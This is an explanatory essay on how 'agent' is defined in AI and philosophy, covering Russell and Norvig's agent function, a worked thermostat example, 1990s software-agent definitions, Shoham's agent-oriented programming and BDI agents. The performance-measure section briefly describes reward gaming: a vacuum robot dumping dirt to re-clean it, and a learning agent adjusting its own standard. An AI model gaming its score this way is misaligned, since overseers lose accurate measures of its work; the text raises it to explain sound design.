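# Agents in computer science and agency in philosophy

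## What are the two meanings of "agent"?

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts. Computer scientists and philosophers both use the word as a basic term, but they set different conditions for it. In computer science, an agent is anything that can be described as receiving inputs from an environment and acting on it. A thermostat is an agent in this thin sense, because it registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. In much of philosophy, an agent is a being that acts intentionally, for reasons, or as the source of its own actions, depending on the account. A thermostat is not an agent in this thick sense. A parent who turns on the heating because the children are cold is an agent in both senses.

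Even the thin sense doesn't cover everything that has an effect. In the very broad sense in which acid acts on metal, agency is virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out. The thin sense requires a system that takes something in and responds to it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a sponge larva swimming toward light with a grain of sand in a current. The two may follow similar paths, but only the larva uses outside input to get something done. A robot vacuum cleaner differs from a speck of dust in a draught in the same way.

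The two senses of "agent" differ partly because the disciplines start from different places. Computer scientists wanted one word that would cover many designs, so the standard AI textbook defines it broadly. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes simpler kinds of agency hard to describe. Longin (2020) argues in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that a narrow notion built on human mental states excludes all artificial systems, while a broad one includes every AI system, so neither distinguishes a humanoid robot from diagnostic software.

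*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" because of the philosophical connotations of "agency". According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), the psychologist Albert Bandura popularised the adjective "agentic" in a 1986 book about human agency, long before software companies began using it.

### Acting for someone else

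In another everyday sense, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of somebody else, as estate agents and literary agents do. Lawyers call the person represented the principal. This sense describes a relation between two parties and is independent of the thin and thick senses. Someone can act for reasons without representing anybody, as a hermit does. A script that pays the rent each month does something on its owner's behalf, though few people would credit it with reasons.

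Products sold as "AI agents" rely on this use, since they appeal to buyers by offering to do things for them, such as booking a flight. This use raises questions of authority. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a system able to delete a database may not have permission to do so for every goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies artificial agents by the mandate they hold. If an owner can still revoke or override the goals, the owner is a principal and the system is a delegated agent, however long it runs by itself. If the owner set the goals at the start and kept no authority over their pursuit, the system counts as autonomous, even though somebody owns it. The law may require more. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) mentions fiduciary relations, in which one party must put another's interests first, as a source of demanding requirements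 for AI agents. Meeting all of these requirements would not by itself show that a system acts for reasons.

### Intention, goals and autonomy

Other words cause similar confusion, including "intention" and "intentionality." An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides later planning and action. Someone who intends to catch the 8:15 train stops weighing whether to go and starts working out when to leave the house. Intentionality is a much broader notion. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. A belief about dinosaurs has intentionality, as do hope and hatred, but none of these settles a person on doing anything. Intentions have it too, because they are about a future action, which no doubt makes the two easier to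 mix up.

If researchers find a state inside a chess program that represents the position of the opposing queen, they have some evidence of aboutness but no evidence yet that the program is settled on taking the queen. This distinction is easy to miss because published work uses the terms inconsistently. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses "intentionality" to mean the ability to act for reasons, whereas Longin uses it to mean the ability to represent things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) broadens "intention" to mean any impetus for action, so that the word applies to both people and software. Authors can define the word this way, but it is a mistake to assume that it has the same meaning in philosophy.

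The word "goal" also has two meanings. An as-if goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because its behaviour fits, without claiming anything about the system's internal states. A represented goal is one that an internal state of the system stands for and that helps to cause its behaviour. For example, two robots might both roll to a charging point when their batteries run low, one by following a learned series of turns and the other by working out a route on a map that shows the charger. While the usual route is clear, the as-if goal of reaching the charger fits both equally well. If someone blocks the corridor, the robot with the map looks for another way round, while the other keeps bumping into the obstacle.

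In *Representation and Agency*, Shea calls the purely behavioural notion "outcome-directedness" and keeps "goal-directedness" for systems with real internal representations. Dung describes the more demanding kind of system as one that calculates the expected value of its actions. It does this by combining a representation of how valuable each outcome is with another of which actions lead to which outcomes. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the probability of *o* given *a*, multiplied by the value of *o*. The robot that has learned a series of turns does not calculate this, because it has stored which actions tend to work but not what outcomes they lead to.

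Some systems do not have even as-if goals. In Dung's account, a chess program has the goal of capturing the queen if ascribing that goal helps someone understand its play. A pocket calculator does not have the goal of getting its sums right, because it does not keep seeking out any state and describing it that way does not help predict what it will do.

It may be hard to find out which kind of goal a system has. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or its internals. One difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, a tennis player who wins in ninety minutes fits both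 the goal of winning and the goal of winning in under two hours. If that conclusion is right, claims about represented goals will be hard to establish, but the two notions would still differ even if nobody could tell which one applied to a system.

"Autonomy" in engineering usually means running unattended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which designers intend a system to operate without its user's involvement, so a program that runs calculations in the background all day is highly autonomous. In moral philosophy the word means self-government, and Immanuel Kant's version requires a moral agent to determine the principles of its own actions. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a system weakly autonomous if it chooses the means to goals that others supply, and strongly autonomous if it can also define its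 own goals and values. Running unattended and self-government can occur separately, since a robot mower can work all summer unattended without deciding whether the grass should be short, and a hospital patient under constant observation may still govern his own life.

Not all technical definitions fall on the engineering side of this distinction. A reference article from the German research institute bidt, *autonomous systems*, gives two. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. An expert forum of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, requires only that it reach a predetermined goal independently. The mower meets only the second definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale that runs from AI as a "tool" through "consultant", "collaborator"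 and "expert" to "agent", the highest level, which means fully autonomous AI. That use of "agent" is stricter than the thin sense, in which a thermostat counts as one.

### Planning agents and language-model agents

Some systems do far more than a thermostat without clearly meeting the thick standard. A planning agent models the results of its options and uses them to choose. A chess engine, for example, searches through the positions that could follow from each legal move, scores them, and plays the move with the best prospects. This definition leaves open whether the engine has intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "planning agency" differently, to mean the capacity to settle on plans and let them organise one's later conduct, whereas a chess engine can start afresh at every move.

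Dung discusses Patrick Butlin's argument that some planning agents act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on that basis. Dung replies that this shows only the expected-value kind of control. For a reason to be the system's own, the system may also need to represent it as a reason, reflect on it, and endorse or reject it. Whether planning agents act for reasons is a hard question, and it helps to have a term for them that does not depend on the answer. Meanwhile, people can study how far ahead a program can plan and what it is likely to do next.

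Much of the current argument concerns language-model agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks. The model alone takes in text and produces text. It starts only when prompted and, as Dung says of unaugmented models, it cannot intervene on the world by itself. The loop lets the model act through the surrounding software. After a user sets a task, such as finding out why a website keeps crashing, the model writes a command. The software runs it, adds the result to the text that the model reads, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. Saved notes can serve as memory between sessions.

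*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* offers a definition that suits such systems. Its main ingredients are goals, memory and a "policy generator", which lets the system choose its actions as it goes, whereas an ordinary process follows a fixed program. This definition is stricter than the thin sense, but it allows the goals to come from the user and does not require the system to have intentions. Chai and Railton likewise say that humans mostly specify the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. So a language-model agent is an agent in the thin sense, and when it compares possible steps before taking one, it is also a planning agent. Whether it is an agent in the thick sense is disputed.

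### The Montreal symposium

On 22 May 2026, IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, brought philosophers and AI researchers together in Montreal to discuss the word. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened the day by asking whether the two groups mean the same thing by "agency".

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed distinguishing three levels of agency and advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy, and may be enough to describe many living systems. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, which Sebo associated most closely with adult humans, also includes self-assessment and the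 ability to revise one's beliefs and desires in response to reasons. In Sebo's view, questions of moral status and responsibility have more to do with intentional and rational agency than with minimal agency.

These levels do not correspond exactly to the thin and thick senses. A thermostat responds to its environment but never adapts, so it may lack even minimal agency, while the thick sense covers both higher levels. Philosophers also disagree about what the lowest level requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that requires an agent to maintain itself through metabolism, so bacteria have minimal agency and artificial systems do not. But Longin applied the same account's conditions to AI systems and found that every kind met them.

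The speakers did not agree on an answer to Weinstock's question. One of them, Tegan Maharaj, blamed many of the disagreements on poor translation between the two fields. But there were also disputes within philosophy. On a single panel, the ethicist Dominic Martin suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense. Facal concludes that disagreements about AI agency often reflect deeper ones about agency itself. Distinguishing the thin sense from the thick one therefore removes a confusion, but philosophers still disagree about what the thick sense requires.

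### Equivocation

The announcement for the event, IVADO's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, warned that public and sometimes scientific debate mixes the two ways of speaking when it credits AI with decisions, choices and even intentions. In an argument this can produce equivocation, an error in which a word changes meaning between the steps. Each step looks true when read alone, and the conclusion still does not follow. A toy example:

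1. This program is an agent.
2. Agents act for reasons. *(The meaning of "agent" changes here.)*
3. Whatever acts for reasons wants something.
4. So this program wants something.

Suppose the program is a language-model agent that sorts email. In the thin sense of "agent", line 1 is true but line 2 is false, since thermostats are also agents in that sense and do not act for reasons. In the thick sense, line 2 is plausible, but nobody has supplied the evidence that line 1 would need. The meaning of "goal" can shift in the same way, from a description that fits the program's behaviour to something the program represents, and then to something it desires.

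The program may still want something despite the slip in the argument, but that claim needs a separate argument. How much argument it needs depends on one's view of the mind. Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to ascribe desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and people who agree may need little more to get from line 1 to line 4.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) finds the same drift in official documents. A European Commission report attributes "reasoning" to agentic AI and explains it as making judgment calls and weighing tradeoffs. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warns that such systems might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". The paper objects that regulators are describing a deliberating agent that does not exist, and so overlook the permissions and interfaces that limit what the software can do. The objection has some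 force against the Commission's wording, but it goes too far against the privacy warning, because a program running unattended can put personal data to a use that its operator never planned, whether or not it intends anything. The warning therefore holds for an agent in the thin sense, though a rule that depended on what the program meant to do would not.

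## What does an AI textbook mean by an agent?

The best-known statement of the thin sense comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through "effectors". The fourth and current edition keeps the definition but replaces "effectors" with "actuators". A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their actuators include hands, legs and voice. Software might sense by receiving keystrokes and act by writing files.

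Because the definition includes the words "can be viewed as", a reader can call a robot an agent without first deciding whether a camera wired to a computer really perceives anything. Somebody only needs to be able to describe the robot in the definition's terms.

Russell and Norvig use "percept" for what the sensors register at a given moment and "percept sequence" for everything they have registered so far. What an agent does can depend on the whole percept sequence and on knowledge that its designer built in, but not on anything it has never sensed. The agent function is the rule that assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the book, write it like this:

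*f* : *P*\* → *A*

Here *P* is the set of possible percepts, *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and *A* is the set of actions.

The agent function describes a system from the outside. In principle, an experimenter could find it by trying every possible input sequence and writing down the responses. The agent program produces those responses inside the system, and the architecture is the device that runs the program, together with its sensors and actuators. Different programs can implement the same function. One calculator might look up square roots in a stored table, while another computes them by improving a guess until it is accurate enough. A user who saw only the display couldn't tell which method each calculator used.

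### A thermostat in full

Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature once a minute. It switches the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and the gap stops the heater from starting and stopping whenever the temperature wobbles around a single value. The percepts are the readings, and the two actions are "on" and "off". For a sequence of readings *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ, the agent function is:

- *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ) = on, if *p*ₜ is below 19
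- *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ) = off, if *p*ₜ is above 21
- *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ) = *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ₋₁), if *p*ₜ is from 19 to 21

The third line means that between the two temperatures the thermostat carries on with whatever it was doing. If the very first reading falls in that range, let the heating stay off. A few entries from the table show how this works:

| Readings so far (°C) | Action |
|---|---|
| 18 | on |
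| 18, 20 | on |
| 18, 20, 22 | off |
| 18, 20, 22, 20 | off |

The second and fourth rows both end with a reading of 20, but the heating is on in one and off in the other. No program that uses only the current reading can produce both results, so the thermostat needs some memory.

The program needs to store only one bit, which records its last command, on or off. When a new reading arrives, the program sets the bit to "on" if the reading is below 19, sets it to "off" if the reading is above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. Then it sends the stored command to the heater. Nothing else about the past affects the command, so the program treats a room that has been warming for ten minutes the same as one that has been warming for three hours. A thermostat that could also sense whether the heater was running wouldn't need even this bit, because the current percept would contain that information.

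A table of the same function would be enormous. Even if each reading counted only as cold, medium or hot, a day's 1,440 readings could form 3¹⁴⁴⁰ different sequences, or about 10⁶⁸⁷. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. They see the main challenge of AI as finding small programs that can replace such tables.

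### Who holds the performance measure?

The performance measure is the standard for judging an agent's behaviour, and it scores the states that the environment goes through. For the thermostat, a homeowner might award one point for every minute in which the room is between 18°C and 22°C, and deduct a little each time the heater starts, since starting wears it out. This standard is in the homeowner's mind, not in the device. The thermostat contains the numbers 19 and 21, but only as switching points. If the homeowner awarded points only for minutes between 19°C and 21°C, the thermostat would lose some in every cycle, because it switches the heater only after the room has left that range. A landlord who pays for the gas might use another measure and call the same thermostat wasteful.

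In the first edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that "some authority" imposes the performance measure from outside. The current edition puts the measure in the mind of the designer or the users, "initially at least", because later chapters describe machines that learn what people want. The third edition's chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, gives a reason for using an outside standard. An agent that judged its own performance could get full marks by deluding itself.

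An outside standard can also reward the wrong behavior. If the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner scores it by how much dirt it picks up, the robot can earn the highest score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig therefore recommend scoring what one wants in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

### Rational agents

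In the textbook's sense, a rational agent responds to each possible percept sequence with an action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in the sequence and its built-in knowledge. The definition refers to expected performance because results also depend on luck. In one of Russell and Norvig's examples, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. His decision to cross was still rational, because he had no way of knowing about the door. It would have been irrational if he hadn't checked for traffic, since he could have improved his prospects by looking first.

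Whether an agent is rational also depends on the performance measure. A vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares might be programmed to suck up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. If it gets a point for each clean square at each moment, and clean squares stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score. But if it also loses a point for each move, the same program does badly, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

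Under this definition, whether an agent is rational depends on what it does and what information it had, not on its motives. Two programs with the same agent function are therefore either both rational or both not. The vacuum cleaner's program is three lines long and contains nothing that represents its score, but it is rational under the first measure. Russell and Norvig deny that machines have desires of their own, and they say that an agent designed this way may do the right thing without knowing why. In the first edition, they traced the approach partly to economics and partly to behaviourist psychology, which tried to explain organisms purely through their responses to stimuli.

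People usually care about motives as well. Suppose two nephews visit their aunt every Sunday, one because he loves her and the other because he hopes to inherit her house. Their agent functions probably differ, because an agent function covers every possible history, including one in which the aunt leaves the house to someone else. In this way, the textbook's approach can reflect a difference in motive. But if the second nephew would behave exactly like the first whatever happened, their agent functions would be the same, though most people would still think better of the first.

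### The five designs

The textbook describes four basic kinds of agent program and a learning design that can improve any of them. Many of its examples involve an automated taxi.

A simple reflex agent responds only to the current percept, using rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". This works if the current percept contains everything relevant. A vacuum cleaner that senses dirt but not its own location can get stuck forever trying to move left from the leftmost square. Choosing directions at random would get it out.

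A model-based reflex agent keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. It stores an internal state and updates it using information about how the world changes and what its own actions do. The taxi might keep the previous camera frame, which lets it distinguish brake lights that have just come on from tail lights that were already on. The agent then follows rules, as a simple reflex agent does. The thermostat, with its single stored bit, is close to this design, but one bit is hardly a model. The first edition's name, a reflex agent "with internal state", fits it better.

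A goal-based agent combines a model with information about which situations are desirable, and picks actions that it predicts will bring those situations about. The reflex taxi brakes because a rule links the brake lights of the car ahead to braking, while the goal-based taxi brakes because it predicts that nothing else will prevent a collision. This makes the goal-based taxi more flexible. If it starts to rain, the taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes as a result. A programmer would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules to get the same effect.

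A utility-based agent uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number instead of just classing it as a success or a failure. Suppose a taxi can take two routes to the airport. The motorway is quick nine times out of ten, with a utility of 10, and jammed otherwise, with a utility of 0, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The back road is slower but always takes the same time, with a utility of 8, so the taxi chooses the motorway. If the chance of a jam rises to three in ten, the motorway's expected utility falls to 7 and the taxi takes the back road. The goal of reaching the airport does not by itself favour either route, since both eventually get there. Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internal version of the performance measure, and an agent that maximises it does well by that measure only if the two agree.

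A learning agent has four parts. The performance element chooses actions, and could follow any of the other designs. A critic compares the results with a fixed standard, and a learning element uses that feedback to change the performance element. A problem generator suggests experiments, such as having an automated taxi try its brakes on a wet road. If passengers leave no tips after a rough ride, the taxi can learn to drive more gently, provided that the standard counts the loss of tips as bad. The agent must not be able to change the standard, because it could then adjust the standard to suit its own behaviour.

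Russell and Norvig call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has learned from its own experience instead of on its designer's knowledge. By that definition, a thermostat with factory-set thresholds has no autonomy, even if nobody touches it for years. Some animals also have little autonomy in this sense. If someone takes away the ball of dung that a dung beetle is about to plug its nest with, the beetle goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway.

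### Which of them are planning agents?

Goal-based agents are planning agents, because they model the results of their options and choose accordingly. Most utility-based agents are too, but the current edition mentions exceptions it calls model-free, which learn which action is best in a situation without learning how the action changes the environment. A model-based reflex agent may have information about the effects of its own actions, but it is not a planning agent, because it uses that information to keep track of the present rather than to compare possible futures. Whether a learning agent plans depends on its performance element.

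Russell and Norvig use "planning agents" more narrowly, for programs that represent the world as a set of variables or related objects. A program that searches for a route between towns also compares the results of its options, but they call it a "problem-solving agent" if it treats each town as a single unit with no internal structure.

The bare definition of an agent requires none of this. A lookup table connected to a thermometer and a heater would qualify. Nor does the definition require an agent to represent a goal. The first edition lists goals for several kinds of agent, such as maximising purity for a refinery controller, but Russell and Norvig add that an agent need not represent these goals, because they only describe how people will judge it. A badly built controller might not even behave as if it were pursuing purity.

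The opening chapter of the textbook's current edition describes what people expect of computer agents, which is that they operate autonomously, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The formal definition in the next chapter includes none of these expectations, so a reader who carries them over will attribute far more to the thermostat than the definition does.

### A tool for analysis

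Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", and they don't intend it to sort everything that exists into two classes. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after sensing "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand it. The first edition uses a clock as an example. Its percept sequence is empty because it senses nothing. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but it is still acting rationally given what it can sense.

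So it matters whether describing something as an agent is useful, as well as whether it is possible. Russell and Norvig's taxi could treat another car either as an agent or as a moving object, like a leaf in the wind. They recommend treating the car as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. They see little to gain from modelling a patient's disease as an agent in a program for medical diagnosis. They also say that AI concentrates on systems with a lot of computing power and difficult decisions to make, which explains why they write more about taxis than about clocks. But this focus does not narrow their definition of an agent.

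### Poole and Mackworth's thermostat

Another AI textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, uses the word at least as broadly. *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1* (Poole and Mackworth 2023) lists thermostats, bacteria and the European Union as agents, and puts a question mark beside books. In an earlier edition of the textbook, the section *Agents* also included the wind and gravity. To separate dogs and robots from things like the wind and gravity, Poole and Mackworth call an agent "purposive" if it has preferences and acts on them, and they group all other agents as "nature". According to *Agents Situated in Environments*, whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling choice. A drug-sniffing dog may count as purposive in one model, while in another a dog is just part of the surroundings.

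They say that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. Russell and Norvig deny that machines have preferences of their own, which looks like a flat contradiction. Most of the difference is in the wording. Both pairs of authors think that the preferences usually come from the designer, and neither thinks that the thermostat needs to represent them. (Whether it has beliefs is a further dispute.)

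Russell and Norvig's wording is safer than Poole and Mackworth's. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats a hot room and lets a cold one get colder. By the owner's performance measure, it is a bad thermostat. But if its preferences are embedded in the mechanism, it is hard to say whether it still prefers a pleasant room or now prefers extremes. Poole and Mackworth's wording does have the advantage of covering systems that acquire preferences while running, which they also discuss. The designer's intentions are a poor guide to what those systems prefer.

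### What so wide a definition is good for

Because the definition is broad, people can use it to compare very different solutions to the same problem. A school could leave its heating to a caretaker, a thermostat or a program that learns when the classrooms are in use. All three take in information about the building and control the same boiler, so the school can apply one performance measure to them all. It can find out which one keeps the pupils warm for the least fuel without deciding whether any of them wants the pupils to be warm. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, states the principle that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good.

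Separating the agent function from the program also helps engineers to say what they want before deciding how to build it. They can then check whether a proposed design could work. For example, the table of readings shows that a thermostat with two switching points needs memory unless it can sense the heater. The idea also connects AI with older fields such as control theory, whose "controller" is, according to *Intelligent Agents*, the same thing as an agent in AI. *Intelligent Agents* adds that for most of the field's history, AI researchers concentrated on separate components, such as vision systems and theorem-provers, instead of whole agents.

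The definition is much less useful for picking out a special class of software, because almost every program meets it. Software researchers complained about this in the 1990s.

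## Why could software researchers of the 1990s not agree on what an agent is?

By the early 1990s, researchers were using "agent" for software that filtered email, gathered information or arranged meetings for its owner. People often asked how these agents differed from other programs. The textbook definition, that an agent senses its environment and acts on it, did not distinguish the two. Franklin and Graesser (1996) explained in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, every program senses and acts, so every program is an agent.

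Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, of the University of Memphis, collected about ten definitions to see whether any did better at distinguishing agents from other programs. Their usual test case was a payroll program, which reads the hours people have worked and prints their pay cheques. A definition that included it would make "agent" mean little more than "program".

### The definitions they collected

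Pattie Maes, who studied software agents at MIT's Media Lab, required an autonomous agent to inhabit a "complex dynamic environment" and pursue the goals or tasks it was designed for. Franklin and Graesser weren't sure that this excluded the payroll program. Paying people is a task, and a large workforce that changes all the time could count as a complex dynamic environment. Three researchers at Apple added persistence, to separate agents from subroutines, which run only when another part of a program calls them. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required an agent to reason about what to do, but on a broad reading even a reflex could count as reasoning.

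Other definitions concerned the agent's dealings with people. An IBM white paper described agents as software that works for a user or another program with "some degree of independence" and some knowledge of the user's goals. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program would qualify under this definition if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Lenny Foner required much more of agents, which had to discuss the task with their users, deserve their trust, and handle misunderstandings on either side sensibly. Michael Coen of MIT defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate. His definition excludes nearly all ordinary software but seems to share almost nothing with most of the others.

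Jose Brustoloni required an agent to act purposefully "in the real world", which ruled out all software, and so nearly everything the other researchers were trying to define. The internet mailing list for software agents declined to offer an authoritative definition.

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its writer had in mind. This would explain why Foner, who was writing about a program called Julia that wandered around an online text game and chatted with the players, put conversation and trust high on the list of an agent's features. It would also explain why the argument was so hard to settle, since researchers could agree about everything Julia did and still disagree about which of its features made it an agent.

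### Franklin and Graesser's own definition

Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent is a system that:

1. is situated in an environment and is part of it
2. senses that environment and acts on it
3. does this over time
4. pursues its own agenda
5. acts in ways that can affect what it senses later

The payroll program can meet the second condition if reading input counts as sensing and printing output counts as acting. But it fails two others, and either failure would be enough to exclude it. It fails the third because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. It fails the fifth because the cheques it prints this month normally have no effect on the hours it reads next month.

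Most spell checkers fail to qualify as agents for the same reasons, but another program with the same task might qualify. Franklin and Graesser thought that a spell checker that corrected mistakes as someone typed might well be an agent, because it would keep running and its corrections would change the text it read next.

A thermostat meets all five conditions. It keeps running, and the heat it calls for changes its next reading. Its agenda comes from its designer, but Franklin and Graesser allowed that, since software agents get their goals the same way. They accepted this result, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They wanted to define the broadest class of agents first, so that others could add requirements to define smaller classes, such as learning agents or mobile agents. They conceded that the broad class was probably too large to be useful by itself.

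The third condition excludes fewer programs than it seems to. A payroll program that started itself every month would sit idle for weeks, but a thermostat that takes a reading once a minute also sits idle between readings, and the definition sets no limit on how long an agent can be idle. The definition therefore relies mostly on the fifth condition to exclude ordinary programs, and that condition is easy to meet. Suppose a few extra lines of code made the payroll program read the company's bank balance and hold back bonuses when it was low. This month's payments would then affect what the program read next month, and it would be close to being an agent.

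Their list of properties is also inconsistent with counting a thermostat as an agent. They say that every agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment", but a thermostat only responds to the temperature. To count it as an agent, they have to read "agenda" very loosely.

Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, partly explained the looser reading. Franklin says that when a company runs its payroll, the user acts and the program is an instrument, like a carpenter's hammer, whereas a thermostat acts for itself, out of a single "drive" to keep the temperature within a range. Franklin adds that this drive is hardwired and that stating it only describes a causal mechanism. Virtual Mattie, a program that emailed seminar announcements, had about half a dozen drives that its architecture represented explicitly. So the thermostat has an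 as-if goal, while Virtual Mattie has something closer to a represented goal. The comparison with the hammer is less convincing, because a homeowner uses a thermostat to warm the house, and it isn't obvious why the thermostat is any less of an instrument than the payroll program.

### The weak and strong notions

In *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of AI. They thought disagreement over the definition might not matter much while people were building useful systems, but they worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term that anyone could apply to anything.

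Wooldridge and Jennings had looked for a single criterion for being an agent in an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (1994), and found problems with each candidate. If autonomous rational action were enough, a transistor would count as an agent. Requiring "high-level" features such as symbolic representations excluded transistors and thermostats, but also the robots of Rodney Brooks, which did impressive things without them. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings instead described two general usages of the term.

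An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

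Despite its name, the weak notion is stricter than the thin sense of "agent". A thermostat is reactive and modestly autonomous, but it has no communication language and takes no initiative. The payroll program is also a doubtful case, though Franklin and Graesser asked what would happen if someone gave it a primitive way to communicate by adding a graphical interface.

Under the strong notion, an agent has the four weak properties and is also "either conceptualised or implemented" using concepts that people usually apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A programmer who implements a system in these terms builds components meant to work like beliefs or intentions, but one who only conceptualises it in these terms may build no such components. A strong agent therefore need not be an agent in the thick sense.

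### Agent-oriented programming

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) is an example of the strong notion. It defines an agent as an entity whose state people view as consisting of mental components, such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Whether something is an agent is therefore "in the mind of the programmer". One could describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes on current whenever it believes that somebody wants it to. Shoham considered this description coherent but not useful, because people already understand how switches work.

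Shoham thought programmers needed a justification for giving mental labels to parts of a machine. If the labels were arbitrary, he wrote, a programmer could swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components "F112" and "F358". He set three conditions for calling a component a belief: there should be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the everyday notion, the component should be shown to obey that theory, and the theory should be of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

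His method builds on object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of modules called objects that send one another messages. Shoham's agents are objects whose internal state must consist of mental components, and whose messages must be of recognised types, such as informing, requesting and offering. The central component is obligation. In slightly simplified notation,

OBL(*t*, *a*, *b*, *φ*)

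means that at time *t*, agent *a* has an obligation to agent *b* that *φ* will be true. A decision is an obligation to oneself:

DEC(*t*, *a*, *φ*) = OBL(*t*, *a*, *a*, *φ*)

Shoham adds rules that make these symbols behave somewhat like what they are named after. For example, an agent takes on an obligation only if it believes that it can and will fulfil it. The obligation lasts until the other party releases the agent or the agent realises that it can't fulfil it. A decision is an agent's obligation to itself, so the agent is free to cancel it.

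Each agent repeatedly reads its messages and updates its beliefs and commitments, then carries out any commitments that have come due. In one of Shoham's examples, a program acts as an airline clerk. When it confirms a passenger's seat, it commits to issuing a boarding pass on the day of the flight. The passenger then asks for a second flight that clashes with the first. The program asks a human supervisor for permission, and the supervisor refuses. On the day of the first flight, the program issues the boarding pass for that booking.

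Shoham's agents have no representation of motivation. The clerk has obligations, but nothing that it is trying to get out of them.

### Belief, desire and intention

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described a design that does include motivation. The beliefs of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system are its information about the world, and its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has currently chosen. They took the idea from Michael Bratman, who held that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

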